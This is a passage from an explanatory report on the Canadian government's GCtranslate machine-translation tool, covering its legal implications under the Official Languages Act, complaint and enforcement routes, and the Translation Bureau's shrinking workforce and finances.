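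The gap probably wasn't a translator's mistake, since federal drafters usually write the two versions of a law side by side. But a machine translation can omit words in the same way, and section 13 also applies to official notices. Suppose an English notice tells people to apply for a grant "in writing by March 1" and the French version leaves out *par écrit* (in writing). A written application satisfies both versions, so a court looking for the shared meaning might well require one. A French reader who applied by phone in February could then lose the grant despite following the French version, which has equal authority.

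That reader would have a better argument under Part IV, where the standard is equal quality. The leading case, *DesRochers* (2009), began when a French-speaking group in Ontario complained about the economic development services a federally funded organization provided to French speakers. According to the Office of the Commissioner of Official Languages' *Protecting Language Rights* (2016), the Supreme Court's decision formally defined the right to federal services of equal quality in both languages. The Court also held that institutions must sometimes take the needs of each language community into account, so identical services may not be enough.

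However, the Court did not set a minimum quality. A service can be equally poor in both languages without breaching this duty, as when a French form is just as confusing as the English original. But if the French omits a condition that the English states clearly, French speakers probably haven't been treated equally. No fixed number of errors makes a translation unlawful, but a misspelled word hardly changes the service, while a wrong deadline can make it useless. Antoine Hersberger of the translators' union described a plausible serious case to Capital Current, in which a taxpayer misses out on a credit because a machine translated the explanation of who qualifies for it.

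The May 2026 notice from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes review of internal texts optional. This could mislead a department that translates a widely used manual for its Ottawa staff, because section 36 requires the department to provide an adequate French manual.

### The English-only files at Statistics Canada

Many offices don't translate their documents at all. An employee of Statistics Canada complained to the Commissioner of Official Languages in 2026 about internal documents that exist only in English. *Des milliers de documents de travail seulement en anglais à Statistique Canada* (Lombardo, 2026) reports that staff share guides, procedures, training materials and meeting notes on two platforms, GCdocs and Confluence. Both have bilingual menus, but most of the content is in English.

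Lombardo estimated that Confluence alone held at least 5,000 English-only files, a rough figure extrapolated from about a hundred documents and dozens of subfolders. In September the Commissioner's office had not yet decided whether the complaint was admissible. Statistics Canada responded that it informs employees of their obligations, and that widely used work documents must be in both languages when the law requires it.

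François Larocque, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Lombardo that the nature of the content is central. A user guide everybody needs is a much stronger case than one team's notes. He still thought that the near-total absence of French suggested a systemic failure, and that technology was no excuse because the platforms work in French.

Lombardo also looked at five important, frequently used documents that did have French versions. In two of them, parts of the English text were missing from the French. Counting untranslated files would not reveal this problem, and an employee who read only the French version might not notice it.

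GCtranslate could make a backlog like this much smaller. If the 5,000 files average 1,000 words each, they total 5 million words, about what PSPC's employees alone put through the tool every five days in 2025. Human revision of everything, at 1,000 words an hour, would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. But the legal duty covers only documents in regular and wide use. If those were a tenth of the total, revision would take 500 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person. It would then be hard to argue that translating those documents is impractical.

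### What a person can do about a bad translation

Anyone can complain to the Commissioner, an officer appointed with Parliament's approval to make sure federal institutions comply with the Act. Under section 58, it doesn't matter which language the person speaks, so an English speaker who notices *poubelle* on a sign can complain. The Commissioner has to investigate unless there is a reason to refuse, such as that the subject is trivial, the person waited too long to complain or the institution has already fixed the problem.

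Complaints about a single mistranslation may often end once the web page is corrected, which is easy to do. Complaining about the practice that led to the error, such as a department publishing machine translations that no translator has checked, is likely to achieve more, because section 63 allows the Commissioner to recommend ending a practice that is likely to lead to breaches.

The Act, available from Justice Canada, allows the Commissioner to summon witnesses, demand documents and enter federal offices. The Commissioner can also open an investigation without a complaint and review any federal policy that affects the use of English and French. The Commissioner could use either power to examine GCtranslate's evaluations, and perhaps the record behind the November 2026 report of errors.

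The Commissioner's findings do not bind the institution, as Soublière and colleagues note. The 2023 amendments added stronger measures, including compliance agreements, in which an institution promises to take specific steps. An agreement about GCtranslate could require a reviser to check every public text and report the errors. A complainant who joins the agreement can't take the same matter to court while the institution complies.

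The Commissioner can also issue orders, a power that Kelly Burke, the current Commissioner, highlighted in an interview in Le Courrier de la Nouvelle-Écosse, *Kelly Burke* (2026). Under section 64.5 of the Official Languages Act, the Commissioner must first have investigated a complaint under Part IV or V, made recommendations and offered the institution a compliance agreement. The institution then gets notice of the planned order and 20 days to respond. A final order takes effect on the 31st business day after the institution receives it. If the institution disobeys, the Commissioner can file the order in Federal Court, which makes it enforceable like the court's own orders. An investigation that the Commissioner opened without a complaint can't lead to such an order.

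The complainant can also apply to the Federal Court under section 77 of the Official Languages Act, normally within 60 days of receiving the results of the investigation. If they have heard nothing after six months, they can apply then. The court may grant whatever remedy it considers "appropriate and just", so it could order a correction or award damages.

The table applies these rules to some made-up examples.

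| Bad translation | Sections | Can the Commissioner issue an order? | Can a complainant go to Federal Court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulation whose French version omits a condition | 7 and 13 | No | Yes |
| A French form with the wrong deadline for a benefit | 22 and 27 | Yes | Yes |
| A garbled French manual that Ottawa staff use every day | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| A garbled chat message between two colleagues | Probably none | No | Probably not |

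Departments are unlikely to be fined. The amended Act allows penalties of up to $25,000, but only against designated transport corporations that serve travellers, and Soublière and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that this power was not yet in force.

### What the Commissioners have said about AI translation

No complaint to the Commissioner about GCtranslate appears to be public, but one may exist, since the Act requires investigations to take place in private.

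Raymond Théberge, the Commissioner when the tool launched, told Capital Current in late 2025 that such tools could support translation and language learning. He also warned that they can "miss cultural nuances" because they often rely on English data, and that the resulting bias could affect the equitable use of French.

Burke took office on March 30, 2026 (Commissioner of Official Languages, 2026), and made AI one of two main subjects of Burke's first annual report that October. Burke wants public servants to have technology that works consistently in both languages and training in how to spot linguistic and cultural bias, according to Lombardo (2026) in *Langues officielles*. Burke also criticized the Treasury Board Secretariat's guide to generative AI for offering no way to correct such bias. The office received 4,110 complaints of all kinds in 2025–26. Lombardo's article does not mention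 GCtranslate.

Burke's request for consistency is a good reason to test GCtranslate separately in each direction. Errors in French output affect people who read French, while errors in English output affect French writers as well as English readers, because an English-speaking manager may judge an employee by a bad translation of their work. The tool's training data gives some reason to suspect that it handles informal French poorly. If it does, employees may decide it is safer to keep writing in English.

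### Does GCtranslate help people work in French?

It might, as the Treasury Board Secretariat has suggested. *Language creates connection*, a post on the Government of Canada's language blog, argues that machine translation in general helps public servants use the official language they prefer, while acknowledging the technology's limits. PSPC told Capital Current that it had seen a "noticeable increase" in translation from French to English since the tool arrived.

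The best evidence for this view comes from the Translation Bureau's figures. About 30% of GCtranslate's output is from French to English, compared with about 7% of professional work for departments. But these figures don't show who wrote the French texts or whether they would otherwise have written them in English.

The 30% may come from French speakers who always wrote in French and used to translate the important parts by hand, as well as from English speakers reading French documents. Users also add to it when they check the tool's French by translating it back into English. If they did this with a tenth of the roughly 266 million words that GCtranslate had translated into French, they would add about 27 million words, almost a quarter of all the words translated from French into English.

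The staged rollout allows a better test. The government could compare the share of documents employees first draft in French in departments that already have GCtranslate and in similar departments still waiting for it, before and after the first group got access. If the share rises only where the tool is available, the tool is probably the cause. The comparison has to happen before the rollout ends in March 2027, because no departments will be waiting after that.

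The case against the tool is that French readers get more of the unrevised text. About 70% of GCtranslate's output is in French, so if error rates were equal in both directions, about 70% of its errors would be in French too. Bilingual employees may also end up correcting French that their English-speaking colleagues can't check. The Federal Court of Appeal considered a related problem in the 2021 Dionne case. According to Lombardo, the court held that an employer must first look for ways to respect both the right to work in one's own language and the public's language rights, and can't leave bilingual employees to make up for the employer's shortcomings. An employee in a designated region who spends an hour a day correcting machine-translated French could reasonably rely on that ruling.

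Part VII of the Act, which commits the government to protecting and promoting French, may also apply. Section 41(7) requires institutions to consider how to avoid or reduce the direct harm that their "structuring decisions" could do to that commitment. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include the term, but giving 350,000 employees a default AI translator could plausibly count as such a decision. If it does, the institutions responsible should have analyzed its effects on French, using research and consultation as far as possible.

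Whether French speakers are better off depends largely on what GCtranslate replaces. An imperfect French guide would probably help the employee at Statistics Canada, who now has to use the English one. In an office that used to send its manuals to the Bureau, the same guide would be worse than what employees had before. Under the Act, the standard for the French text is the English text, not what was there before, so a machine translation can help its readers and still fall short of what the law requires.

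## What does the tool mean for the government's human translators?

The Translation Bureau plans to employ 339 fewer people by 2030, and it made that plan before anyone could use GCtranslate. The tool probably explains only a small part of the Bureau's shrinkage so far. It could matter more from now on, because the Bureau earns most of its income from translations departments order.

### The plan to lose 339 employees

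Under its business plan for 2025 to 2030, the Bureau would cut 339 employees over five years through "natural attrition", meaning it wouldn't replace everyone who retires or resigns. The Canadian Press obtained highlights of the plan in March 2025, and they appeared in CFJC Today's *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (2025). The stated aim is to keep the Bureau financially viable, and the document cites an overall drop in the industry's demand for traditional translation.

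The Translation Bureau plans to shrink through attrition, so nobody has to lose a job, but there will be fewer jobs for new graduates. *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), a press release from the translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), condemned the elimination of 339 positions "through attrition", nearly a quarter of the workforce. Some reports make the cuts sound like layoffs. Capital Current, for example, later wrote that, by CAPE's estimate, 339 workers "will lose their jobs". Mario Morneau, a PSPC spokesperson, told Morrison that the departures would include administrators and managers as well as translators, and that the final number could vary with demand.

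The Translation Bureau lost 97 employees in the plan's first year.

| Employees | March 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 730 | 683 | −47 |
| Interpreters | 73 | 75 | +2 |
| Terminologists | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Administration, policy and other | 435 | 383 | −52 |
| Total | 1,269 | 1,172 | −97 |

At an even pace, about 68 people would leave each year, so the Bureau is ahead of schedule. More than half of the net loss was in jobs other than translation, interpretation and terminology.

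The plan's starting headcount is unclear. If 339 is nearly 25% of the workforce, the starting number was a little over 1,350, which is more than the Bureau had in March 2025. That number may include vacant positions or come from an earlier date. The Bureau would have about 930 employees in 2030 if it started from 1,269, or a little over 1,000 if it started from the higher number.

### Why fewer orders mean less money

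The Bureau has run on a revolving fund since 1995. Departments pay into the fund for their translations, and the Bureau uses it to pay its staff and suppliers. According to the Public Accounts of Canada's *Translation Bureau Revolving Fund* (2025), the fund works on a "cost recovery basis", so its clients are supposed to cover its costs. Parliament pays for its own translation and interpretation from a separate budget, which was $49.4 million in 2025–26.

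Departments don't have to use the Bureau. They can also buy translation from private companies (Bohbot, *The Canadian Translation Bureau*). Lymburner, the Bureau's chief executive, told MPs in October 2025 that traditional translation was a "relatively expensive service" and that departments' demand for it had been falling for several years (Standing Committee on Official Languages, *Evidence*, 2025).

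The fund took in $141.6 million in 2025–26 and spent $146.3 million, a shortfall of $4.7 million. A year earlier, revenue was $166.7 million and spending was $163.1 million, according to the Translation Bureau. Revenue fell by 15% while spending fell by 10%.

The drop in words translated for departments can explain nearly all of the lost revenue. In 2024–25, the fund earned $120.1 million from translation and the Bureau translated 262.7 million words for departments, or about 46 cents a word. Departments ordered about 53 million fewer words the next year. At 46 cents each, those words would have brought in about $24 million, and total revenue fell by $25 million. This estimate is rough because prices may have changed and the Bureau also sold fewer hours of interpretation.

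The Bureau can run a deficit for a while. Parliament lets the fund draw up to $30 million to cover accumulated deficits and other needs, and $28.4 million of that was left in March 2025, according to the Public Accounts of Canada. After the latest shortfall, about $24 million should remain, enough for five more years like 2025–26. But if revenue fell by another $25 million while spending stayed the same, the fund would need about $30 million that year. The Bureau therefore has a reason to shrink if it expects orders to keep falling, and about three quarters of its spending is on salaries.

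### Could there be too few people to revise AI translations?

It could happen, but several things would have to go wrong together, and the published figures don't yet show a shortage.

For each translator to have less time for revision, the number of translators would have to fall faster than their other work. In 2025–26, the number of translators fell by 6%, while the number of words that professionals translated fell by 22%. On those figures alone, each translator should have had more time for revision.

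Hersberger, the union vice-president, told Reevely and Hemmadi in May 2025 that translators' workloads were growing because the Bureau was sending less work to freelancers. Hersberger said requests to revise AI translations would add to those workloads.

Both accounts can be true, because the Bureau's word count appears to include freelancers' work. As an invented example, suppose freelancers translated 40% of the words in 2024–25 and 25% in 2025–26. The Bureau's own translators would then have translated about 195 million words in the first year and 190 million in the second. With 47 fewer translators, each would have translated 4% more words on average, even though the total fell by more than a fifth.

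The accounts fit this explanation. Spending on professional and special services, which presumably includes most of the freelancers, fell from $34.3 million in 2023–24 to $24.3 million in 2024–25, before GCtranslate existed. In 2025–26, the fund's non-salary spending fell by 21% and its salary spending by 6%. Freelancers have probably borne much of the decline so far, so the Bureau has less outsourced work left to bring back in-house. Further drops in demand would therefore affect its own staff more directly.

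The number of people needed also depends on how often GCtranslate's users ask for a revision, and the Bureau has not published that figure. The table assumes that the tool translates 400 million words a year and that a reviser checks 1,000 words an hour and works 1,500 hours a year.

| Share of output sent for revision | Words to revise | Full-time revisers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 million | 3 |
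| 5% | 20 million | 13 |
| 25% | 100 million | 67 |

If professionals had to review 1% or even 5% of the tool's output, the Bureau could manage easily. At 25%, the work would occupy a tenth of its present translators. The tool's volume may also grow well past 400 million words as more departments join. The Treasury Board Secretariat's rule that a professional must review high-impact translations could push the share up if departments start running public documents through the tool instead of ordering translations.

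That shift could also reduce the Bureau's income. Revising a text usually takes less time than translating it, so the Bureau would presumably charge less for revision. The Bureau might then earn too little to keep its revisers, even if they had plenty of work.

Attrition makes this harder to manage, because the Bureau can't choose who leaves. Retirements remove the most experienced people, who are likely to be among the best revisers. Replacements may also be scarce, since the Bureau had 36 student translators in 2025–26, down from 69 the year before.

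Freelancers could fill a gap. Morneau said that the Bureau would keep the in-house capacity it needs and continue to use Canada's language industry. But the Bureau would have to rehire after demand for revision rose, and the industry would have to keep enough qualified people until then.

### Why demand is falling

The decline began before GCtranslate. The Bureau blamed the 17% fall in 2023–24 on free online translators and departments' own tools. In 2024–25, the fund's translation revenue fell by another 9%, and the total number of words, including Parliament's, fell by 12%. Some departments may also have switched to cheaper private suppliers.

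In 2025–26, the number of words translated for departments fell by 20%, or 53 million words. If the earlier causes alone would have produced another 9% drop, they account for about 24 million of those words, leaving about 29 million unexplained. If they would have produced another 17% drop, only about 8 million are unexplained. Any effect of GCtranslate is part of that remainder, along with the effects of budget cuts, the election and any further growth in the use of free tools.

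GCtranslate could not have taken much work from the Bureau that year. PSPC, the only department that had the tool until late September, probably orders about 15 million words a year. Even if it had stopped ordering translations on launch day, the Bureau would have lost only about 12 million words by the end of March. The organizations that joined in September include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which is large, so the maximum possible loss from all of them together is higher. But they surely kept ordering translations of at least their public documents.

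The election explains another part of the drop. The Bureau translated about 43 million words for Parliament in 2025–26, down from nearly 60 million, and says this work returned to its usual pace only in September. This decrease of about 17 million words is almost a quarter of the total decline, but it did not cause the fund's shortfall because Parliament's translations have their own budget. The campaign may also have slowed departments' publishing for a few weeks, but the Bureau's figures don't show this effect separately.

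Budget cuts probably came too late to explain much of the year's decline. The government announced its large reductions in November 2025, more than halfway through the fiscal year. It plans to remove 16,000 full-time jobs by 2028–29, leaving about 330,000 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Reductions in the Public Service* (2026)), a cut of just under 5%. If the departing employees would have ordered as much translation as their colleagues, demand would fall by about 5% over several years, much less than the 20% drop in a single year.

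The pressure to save money could have a larger effect than the lost jobs. A manager who has to cut spending can easily stop paying 46 cents a word to translate an internal document when GCtranslate is free. Public Services and Procurement Canada (2026) gives saving "time and money" as one purpose of the GCtranslate rollout. In such a case, translators lose the order both because the manager has to cut spending and because GCtranslate offers a way to do it.

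The figures for 2026–27 will be more informative, because 69 organizations had the tool by June 2026 and others will wait until March 2027. The Bureau knows what each client orders, so it could check whether orders fall faster where employees have GCtranslate. But it would need to compare departments with similar budget cuts.

### The dispute of October 2026

CAPE renewed its criticism of the plan on October 19, 2026. According to Morrison, the union argued that French speakers suffer when quality drops because over 90% of federal translation is from English to French. It called the result a "two-tier system". The joint news conference with opposition MPs the next day took place on the eve of collective bargaining, according to Rebei, so the unions had another reason to seek attention.

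Yves Perron, one of the Bloc Québécois MPs who took part, had told the House of Commons in September that the government could not use French "as a shield against Donald Trump" and then treat it as an expense to cut. He called AI a useful tool that can't replace human judgment, and said worsening working conditions would not attract the next generation of translators.

The union is right about who would be affected. If 93% of professional translation for departments was into French in both years, departments received about 49 million fewer professionally translated French words in 2025–26 than the year before. GCtranslate produced far more than 49 million words of French, but professionals probably didn't review most of them.

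The claim that quality has dropped is much harder to support. CAPE predicted in 2025 that the plan would force translators to work faster and that their work would suffer, but there are no published quality scores for the Bureau's translations before and after the cuts. Lymburner told MPs that it might be too soon to see whether the new tools were hurting quality, and that the Bureau was monitoring it. The errors that MobileSyrup reported in November came from GCtranslate, so they aren't evidence that translators' work has become worse. They would support the union's case if departments were using the tool for texts they previously sent to the Bureau.

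The word "cuts" also doesn't fully describe what happened, because in the plan's first year the Bureau lost customers much faster than it lost translators. Stopping the attrition would not bring those customers back. To protect French, the government would also have to pay for translation some other way or require departments to order it.

The government argues that GCtranslate handles routine text while translators concentrate on harder work. In its June 2026 news release, it said that professionals still play a "critical role" in ensuring quality and supporting complex requests. PSPC spokesperson Michèle LaRose told Capital Current that translators could direct their expertise to "complex, high-value" content.

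This is a plausible description of how departments divide texts between the tool and the Bureau, since Lymburner said that they still send the Bureau their most important documents. The claim that the tool frees up translators is less convincing, because most of what employees put through GCtranslate, such as emails, probably never went to a translator before.

When the tool takes over a text from a translator, the Bureau loses the fee for it, and it can only afford to give the translator something harder if a department orders it. If complex orders had grown enough to make up for the lost fees, revenue should not have fallen by 15%. The Bureau doesn't publish its volume by difficulty, so complex work could still have grown a little while routine work fell sharply.

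Terminology is one kind of specialized work that the Bureau counts, and it has declined. The Bureau created nearly 2,700 records in its terminology bank in 2025–26, down from over 4,900 the year before, and updated about 9,700, down from 12,300. The number of terminologists didn't change. The decline may have an ordinary cause, such as one large project ending, but one wouldn't expect it if language experts were gaining time for specialized work.

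The division of labour may not last either. The internal documents Reevely and Hemmadi obtained describe longer-term plans for specialized translation tools for technical fields, and eventually for AI-assisted live interpretation. A good tool for technical texts would compete with human translators for the work the government says it is leaving to them.

Kelly Burke, the Commissioner of Official Languages, told Morrison that AI can be useful for translation when institutions deploy it properly, but that a qualified professional has to be involved to avoid errors. The Commissioner's annual report says that institutions must consider language obligations when they cut budgets, and Burke promised to monitor the situation closely. Morneau said the Bureau would adjust its plans if demand increased.

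### Does the tool need translators to keep working?

GCtranslate depends on translators for its training texts, including the curated data for future retraining. If they translate less, the model will have less new material to learn from.

A smaller supply of new translations would hardly change the size of the training corpus. The 253 million words that professionals translated in 2025–26 would add about 3% to the corpus's 8 billion words, or 6% if that total counts both languages. At the 2023–24 level of 371 million words, the additions would be about 5% or 9%. That difference is unlikely to make the model noticeably worse.

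New terms are a more serious concern, because the old archive has no examples of them. A few hundred good sentences might be enough to train the model on one term, so the Bureau could keep up with a smaller staff if translators still handled the announcements where new terms first appear. The risk is greater in fields where departments stop ordering translations altogether. The drop in new terminology records may be an early sign of trouble, although the Bureau hasn't said whether it uses those records to train the model.

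Professionals translate especially little text from French to English. If GCtranslate takes over most of that work, the Bureau will have few new professional translations to use in improving the tool's French-to-English output.

The Bureau could make up some of the difference by saving revisers' corrections to GCtranslate's output, which show where the tool goes wrong. But employees who accept a translation without checking it would leave no correction, and the Bureau should not feed those translations back into the model as if a professional had approved them.

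There is no evidence yet that the smaller supply has harmed GCtranslate. The government has published no test results from before and after retraining, and the fall in volume is too recent to have affected much of the archive. The tool may even be improving, since the Bureau has been cleaning its data. Any damage would probably appear slowly, first as outdated or inconsistent terms.

### What translators say about the work

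Many translators already spend more time correcting texts than writing them. In a Government of Canada profile for the Bureau's 90th anniversary, a translator named Pamela said she now spends most of her time revising. She finds it harder to work on someone else's text, because a reviser has to catch every error without rewriting too much or adding new mistakes. The profile is about revision in general, but revising a machine's draft is hard for the same reason.

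McLennan, the head of Manitoba's translators' association, objects to correction becoming the whole job. "Do we want to turn translation into correction work?" McLennan asked Semah in French in November 2026. McLennan called translation an invisible profession and said AI benefits because people think translators just exchange one word for another. The work also includes research, choosing the right level of language and keeping terms consistent, and McLennan said AI still has trouble with consistency.

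Semah also reported that employers who impose translation software are causing lower rates, tight deadlines and worse working conditions. Lower rates mainly affect freelancers, since the Bureau's employees have salaries, but employees face the equivalent danger of a higher quota. In their open letter of April 2025 (CAPE, 2025), the translation professors also warned that the promised efficiency might come from raising productivity thresholds, at the expense of translators and their texts. Nearly 70 academics backed the protest, according to CAPE. There is no public information on whether the Bureau has raised its quotas since then.

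Hersberger doesn't want the Bureau to avoid AI. The union proposes funding the Bureau well enough for translators to experiment with new technology while maintaining quality. Elizabeth Marshman, who teaches translation at the University of Ottawa, was unsure whether AI would cause a net loss of jobs but told Capital Current that she did "not fear the elimination of human language professionals any time soon".

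Lymburner expects the Bureau to sell several levels of service, from minimal, very fast translation to complex documents with one or more reviews. Translators would still have work at the upper levels, but people have to train for it first. Lymburner admitted to MPs that AI may deter young people from becoming translators or interpreters, and said the Bureau was working with universities to modernize their courses. So far the Bureau's support for students has grown mostly in interpretation, where it awarded 52 scholarships in 2025–26, up from 19.
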